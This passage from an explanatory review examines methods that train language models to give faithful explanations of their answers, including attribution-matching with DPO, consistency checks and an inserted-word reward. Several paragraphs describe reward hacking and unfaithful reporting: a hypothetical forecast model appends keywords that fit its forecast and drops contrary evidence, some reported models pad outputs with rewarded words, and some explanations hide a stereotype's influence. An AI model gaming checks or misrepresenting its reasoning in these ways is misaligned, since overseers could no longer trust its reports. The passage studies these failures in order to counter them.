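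Training a model on the check can make passing it weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose 20 of 100 explanations are faithful. All 20 pass, and so do 20 of the 80 unfaithful ones, so half of the explanations that pass are faithful. If training raises the number of unfaithful explanations that pass from 20 to 70 but makes none of them faithful, the share falls to 20 out of 90, or 22%.

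Some faithful explanations are also probably inconsistent. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a review is truthful and writes, "The guest names the room number, but the rest reads like an advert." If adding this explanation lowers the probability to 60%, *C* is −0.44 and the explanation fails, yet it may accurately list what the model weighed. The explanation "I saw no strong evidence and chose the more common answer" could also be true, and would score about 0.

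One can reply, as with the car park's pumps, that the sentence about the room number is merely incomplete. That works when an answer rests on a balance of evidence, but not when it is a default or a random choice. Zhao and Daumé's argument is about explanations of a deductive or lawlike process, so it may not cover such cases.

Even where the argument holds, an explanation only has to favour the answer, not favour it strongly. Training on the highest-scoring explanations rewards a model for leaving out its uncertainty. Mayne and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful model should report any uncertainty in its explanation, but they never saw a model do this.

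### Matching the words behind the answer

A model's explanation can support its answer and still depend on different parts of the question than the answer does. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each word of a question contributed to the model's answer and to its explanation, then compares the two sets of estimates. Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP makes the same comparison but takes over four minutes per example. Admoni and colleagues used faster methods to build the *Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank*, which covers more than 85,000 answers that two small Llama models gave to multiple-choice questions, and 428,000 explanations, about five per answer.

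The study used two methods to estimate a word's importance. LIME hides random words and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the model's output. Layer integrated gradients (LIG) adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input goes from blank to complete.

The researchers preferred to compare the lists by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the words, rather than cosine similarity, which also uses the sizes of the numbers. Suppose four words have importance scores of 10, 3, 2 and 1 for the answer, and 10, 1, 2 and 3 for the explanation. The cosine similarity is 0.96 because the first word dominates, but the rank correlation is only 0.2. With LIME and the larger model, the worst and best of five explanations for common-sense questions differed little by cosine similarity, averaging 0.08 and 0.09, but differed more by rank correlation, averaging 0.05 and 0.32.

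Rank correlation therefore separates explanations better, which is useful for choosing training pairs. But a wider spread doesn't prove that rank correlation is more accurate. Small errors in the estimates can reorder words that hardly matter, and rank correlation gives those words as much weight as the important ones.

The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the best of the five explanations over the worst. On the common-sense questions, the larger model's average rank correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206. Training only on the best explanations lowered it to 0.107. On a set of science questions, the average for the worst of the five rose from −0.019 to 0.018. Admoni and colleagues call this a 92.6% improvement, though a percentage change has no clear meaning when a score changes sign.

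Rank correlations also rose on two other sets of questions, by 9.5% to 14.3%, when the trained model both answered the questions and explained its answers. When it explained the original model's answers, the change ranged from a 6.0% fall to a 17.4% rise. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changes in how the model answers. The larger model also became 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points less accurate on the new questions.

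Training with either LIME or LIG brought little or no improvement when measured with the other method. The two methods picked the same best explanation for about 20% of questions, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random orderings of five explanations would agree just as often, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

The researchers trained only on rank correlation, but cosine similarity improved too. They conclude that the training didn't exploit quirks of one method. This isn't convincing, because both scores use the same estimates of importance, so an error in those estimates could raise both.

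### Learning to add the right words

A keyword rule would be much easier to exploit. Suppose developers reward the housing model whenever its text and its forecast point the same way. The model could end each justification with "so sales should rise" or "so sales should fall", whichever fits the forecast, and avoid keywords for the other direction. "Two factories are closing, so sales should rise" would earn the full reward. Agreement and coverage could both reach 100% among forecasts that moved, even if the model's reasons were no better. The model would also learn to leave out evidence on the other side, because a conflict case earns nothing. Under the lenient policy, it could exploit the rule by using no keywords at all.

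No published study appears to have trained a model on a directional keyword rule like this one. But other rewards for matching words have led to similar behaviour. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model rewarded for naming the right emotions produced long lists of emotion words, because extra guesses were not penalised. A model in *MaskSearch* (2025) padded its answers with irrelevant text to include more of the expected words. When the researchers penalised length, it listed possible answers instead.

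*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which turned the inserted-word test into a reward. A model earned the reward by mentioning an inserted word that had changed its answer, or by not mentioning one that hadn't. The two cases were equally common, so a model that always or never mentioned the word would earn only half the reward. The correlation between a word's influence on the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B.

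Explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the word, but the models did not start copying the prompt. Some of the gain may not be real, because the researchers decided which words were influential before training and didn't recheck as the models changed. The string match also doesn't distinguish denying a word's influence from acknowledging it.

This result offers little reassurance about a keyword rule. Cheah and colleagues' models had to learn which words influenced them, and the answer alone doesn't reveal that. Under a keyword rule, the forecast alone shows which word to add, so training on equal numbers of rises and falls wouldn't prevent a model from satisfying the rule by adding that word.

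A language model can check an explanation for more than keywords. In *CLARity*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that when a model was rewarded only for correct answers to legal exam questions, its reasoning contradicted its answer in 31% of responses, up from 7%. They then had a small model list the options the reasoning endorsed, and penalised any mismatch with the final answer. They also penalised reasoning without a clear judgement, because vague reasoning could otherwise pass the check. After this training, 94.1% of legal responses were consistent, compared with 69.3% under ordinary training, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 56.4% rather than 58.5%.

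Even a good reader of the text can't see what caused the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, asked a model to fill in a pronoun in sentences about people's jobs without relying on stereotypes. They chose DPO pairs using scores from a second model that saw only the prompt and the response. The share of explanations that hid a stereotype's influence rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with one scoring model, but hardly changed with another.

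Ferreira and colleagues then replaced the job with a neutral word such as "person". If the pronoun changed, they added an admission of stereotyping to the response before scoring it. With the scoring model that had made the problem worse, this reduced the share to between 10.7% and 12.3%.
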